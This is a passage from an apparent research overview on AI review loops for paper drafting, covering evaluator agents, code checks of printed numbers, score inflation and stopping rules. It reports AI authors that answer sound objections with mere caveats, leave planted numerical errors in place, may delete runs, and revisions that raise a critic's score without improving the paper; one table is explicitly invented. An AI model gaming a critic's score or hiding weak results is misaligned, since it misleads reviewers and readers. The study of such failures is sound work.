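A larger panel also gives the author more comments to sort through. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) studied 20 computer-architecture submissions. Going from four to ten reviewers based on Claude Opus 4.7 raised the average number of comments per paper from 38 to 94, and false alarms from 9 to 29. An author that acts on every comment would then make 29 unnecessary changes, each of which could damage the paper.

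Adding one human reviewer to the loop may help more than adding several models. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that AI reviewers listed concrete technical problems exhaustively, while human reviewers remained the main source of higher-level objections. The human's time is probably best spent asking whether the question and the contribution are worth pursuing.

### Letting the critic see the evidence

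Access to run records helps reviewers catch false claims that look convincing on the page. Reviewers with the records found serious problems in ResearchArena's papers that the Stanford Reviewer had missed. *AutoResearch* (August 2026) describes a system that builds this access into the loop.

In AutoResearch, one group of agents plans and runs the experiments. An evaluator with a fresh context then receives the hypothesis, plan, output files and success criteria, but not those agents' reasoning. It returns a pass, a partial pass or a fail, and anything short of a pass sends the work back for diagnosis, revision or another run. The system accepts a claim only if the evaluator finds that saved evidence, such as a log or result file, supports it.

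The developers compared AutoResearch with four other systems on two tasks. One was to improve a method for matching satellite images with captions, and the other was to multiply large matrices quickly and accurately. They audited what each system produced and counted confirmed "issue events".

| System | Image matching | Matrix multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| AutoResearch | 5 | 4 |
| R&D-Agent | 11 | 5 |
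| AutoResearchClaw | 15 | 7 |
| Agent Laboratory | 18 | 5 |
| The AI Scientist | 27 | 8 |

*AutoResearch* does not define "issue event" or say who confirmed the events. It also compares whole systems, so the lower counts could come from better planning or coding rather than from the evaluator. On the matrix task, AutoResearch had only one fewer issue than the next-best systems.

The matrix task is a good example of a check working. The calculation had to finish within 200 milliseconds, match two reference results closely, and vary in speed by less than 20% over ten trials. The first attempt was fast and accurate, but its speed varied too much. The system found that it had confused processor time, which adds up the work of several threads, with elapsed time. In a corrected rerun, the calculation took 3.4 milliseconds. A critic that read only a report of the fast, accurate result would have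 had little reason to object. The failure was found because the task had set a numerical limit on variation in advance.

Reading records takes longer than reading a paper, and it still cannot reveal runs that the agent deleted.

### Tests in place of opinion

Judges agree much more when they have a right answer to compare with. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), three AI judges used a list of errors that researchers had planted in papers to decide whether a review had noticed them. Their agreement was 0.90 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. When they judged whether an objection to an unaltered paper was valid, their agreement was only 0.32 to 0.58.

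*PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) uses a test instead of opinion to find one common problem, wrong numbers in the text. For each number in its draft, the agent also writes a few lines of code that calculate the value from the raw data. A program reruns that code and compares the result with the printed number. Nguyen and Bagci planted 138 errors in 24 drafts, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 revise each draft in response to a review, and varied only how the check worked.

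| Check | Planted errors left per paper | Author's turns per paper | New review score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.08 | 7.1 | 27.0 |
| Available if the author asks for it | 2.96 | 6.6 | 26.8 |
| Random refusal of edits, with no check | 2.71 | 16.5 | 26.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 audits the finished paper | 0.12 | 14.0 | 27.2 |
| Automatic message after each edit | 0.00 | 8.7 | 27.0 |
| Automatic refusal of wrong numbers | 0.00 | 19.9 | 26.9 |
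| Program fills in the numbers | 0.00 | 7.8 | 27.5 |

The check removed every planted error when it ran automatically, but Sonnet did no better with an optional check than with none. The audit by Opus removed nearly all the planted errors, but it added 18.6 turns per paper and led the author to change some numbers that were probably right.

The review scores barely changed, even when no errors remained. In a separate test, Nguyen and Bagci altered five numbers in each of 60 papers to contradict the rest of the text. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, yet the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. Keeping the highest-scoring revision therefore does little to favor drafts with correct numbers. The results of such tests should by themselves decide whether a revision is acceptable, instead of feeding into an overall score.

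The check also doesn't verify that the code calculates what the sentence describes. In one draft, the code counted 14 data series and passed, but two were variants of others, so the right number was 12. Authors that had to supply code also added only 10 to 13 new numbers per paper, compared with 31 without the check, and some of the missing analyses might have been useful.

### How to measure what is left

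A held-out judge helps show how far to trust the self-score, as the Stanford Reviewer did for Vats and colleagues, though it does not make the loop's critic more accurate. The judge has to stay out of the loop completely, because if the developer uses it to pick the best version or decide when to stop, its noise and biases also affect the result.

A fair measurement of inflation growth could go as follows:

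1. Fix the number of rounds in advance, and run the loop on a sample of papers.
2. Put an unedited copy of each first draft through the same number of reviews.
3. Keep the first draft, the final version and the version that the loop's critic scored highest.
4. Remove version numbers, lists of changes and remarks about earlier drafts, then shuffle the versions.
5. Have the critic's model and a held-out judge score each version five times, in a new session each time.
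6. Report the average gain for the final version as well as for the best one.

Hatzel and colleagues found that 27% of scores rise with no editing. They could detect this only because they included unedited copies, which are easy to leave out.

Repeated scoring matters just as much. In the first run of Song's experiment, the new session scored higher than a single review in the original session, 37.2% to 25.7%. In the next run it scored lower, 25.0% to 28.6%. Song had reported a clear advantage from the first run and later withdrew that conclusion.

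The table gives invented results for a loop in which the critic keeps one continuous conversation. All scores are averages over 20 papers on the same 10-point scale.

| Source of score | First draft | Final version | Highest-scoring version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic in the loop, revised papers | 5.0 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| Critic in the loop, unedited copies | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| Same model in new sessions | 5.0 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
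| Held-out judge | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.8 |

A developer could advertise a gain of 1.8 points, from 5.0 to 6.8. But taking the highest score adds 0.7 points even for papers that nobody edited. The final version is a better guide because nobody chose it for its score. It gains 1.2 points when scored in the loop but only 0.7 when the same model scores it in new sessions, so the conversation accounts for about 0.5. The gain is 0.3 under the held-out judge, and the other 0.4 probably reflects preferences specific to the critic.

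Inflation in this example grows from 0.6 points to 1.5. That 0.9-point increase is three-quarters of the reported gain in the final version.

Reading each version several times reduces the number of papers needed to measure the average gain. Suppose that single readings have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and that real gains have the same standard deviation across papers. With 20 papers and one reading of each version, the standard error of the average gain is 0.19, so a real gain of 0.3 would be hard to distinguish from chance. Five readings of each version reduce the standard error to 0.13. Using 40 papers with one reading of each version would do about as well, but extra readings are usually cheaper than extra papers. At the $65 per paper that Vats and colleagues spent on revision, the 20 extra papers would cost $1,300.

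The procedure depends on both judges using the same scale, and the Agents4Science scores show how unlikely that is. One solution is to have both judges score a set of human-written papers first and use those scores to convert one scale to the other. Even then, an AI judge may share the critic's preferences, which would make the measured inflation too low. Blinded human scores for some of the papers, and a check of their run records, would show whether this is a serious problem.

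### When should the loop stop?

A loop that stops at a threshold score can stop because of a lucky reading. In the earlier example of a paper half a point below the threshold, confirming each passing score with a second reading in a new session would cut the chance of a lucky pass within four rounds from about 50% to about 10%. A paper half a point above the threshold would still pass both readings 71% of the time in any given round. Confirmation therefore takes little extra work and protects against noise, but a paper whose revisions raised the critic's score without improving the paper will also pass both readings.

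A loop that runs until the critic has no more objections may never end. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, asked Opus 4.6 to review the same 30 pieces of work a second time in a new session, after showing it questions and answers from the first round. On average, the second review found 0.37 more planted errors and added 3.24 false alarms, or about nine false alarms for each new error. In half the pieces, it found no new planted errors.

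The ratio may exaggerate the problem, because any objection that did not match a planted error counted as false. Some of those objections may have identified real faults in the model's original work. The work also stayed the same between reviews, whereas revisions in a loop would give the critic more new material. Still, a model asked for faults will usually supply some, and an author that has to answer them all will keep editing. A better rule would count only objections serious enough to block publication.

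A fixed number of rounds avoids both problems, as long as the developer reports the last version. It also limits how long inflation can grow, but it can end the work too early.

When a goal is measurable, progress toward it is a better guide than any review. AutoResearch set a target for each of three data-science competitions. On predicting who survived the Titanic, accuracy rose from 0.822 to 0.843, passing the target of 0.830, and the system decided to expand the work. On predicting house prices, it came close to the target and kept revising. On classifying tweets about disasters, the score rose from 0.763 to 0.805, but this was short of the 0.835 target and the last changes had added little, so the system stopped and recorded a negative result. The final result should still be measured on data the agent has not used, since some of the changes it kept may have worked by chance.

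### When the agent ignores good criticism

King and Worthington found that AI can already write good criticism, but such criticism does not help if the author fails to act on it. In the two shadow evaluations, the agents mostly answered sound objections with caveats.

*PaperAnchor* shows that how criticism reaches the author can matter as much as its content. An automatic message gave the line, the wrong number and the value calculated from the data, at a point when one edit would fix the problem. Sonnet then corrected the errors, even when instructed not to weaken the paper's main results. With only the optional check, Sonnet left about half of the errors in place, Haiku 5.5 about one in seven, and Opus 5.5 none, though Haiku and Opus took five to six times as many turns as Sonnet.

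An objection to the basis of a study is harder to deliver in this way, because no program can calculate the right answer. A loop could at least separate the one or two objections that would sink the paper from the many minor ones. The author would then have to answer each serious objection with new evidence, withdraw the claim, or mark the objection as unresolved. A caveat would not count as an answer. If two fresh-context critics in a row raised the same central objection, the loop would stop revising the text and return to the research.

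That last step might have sent the TabPFN agent back to look for a working detector.
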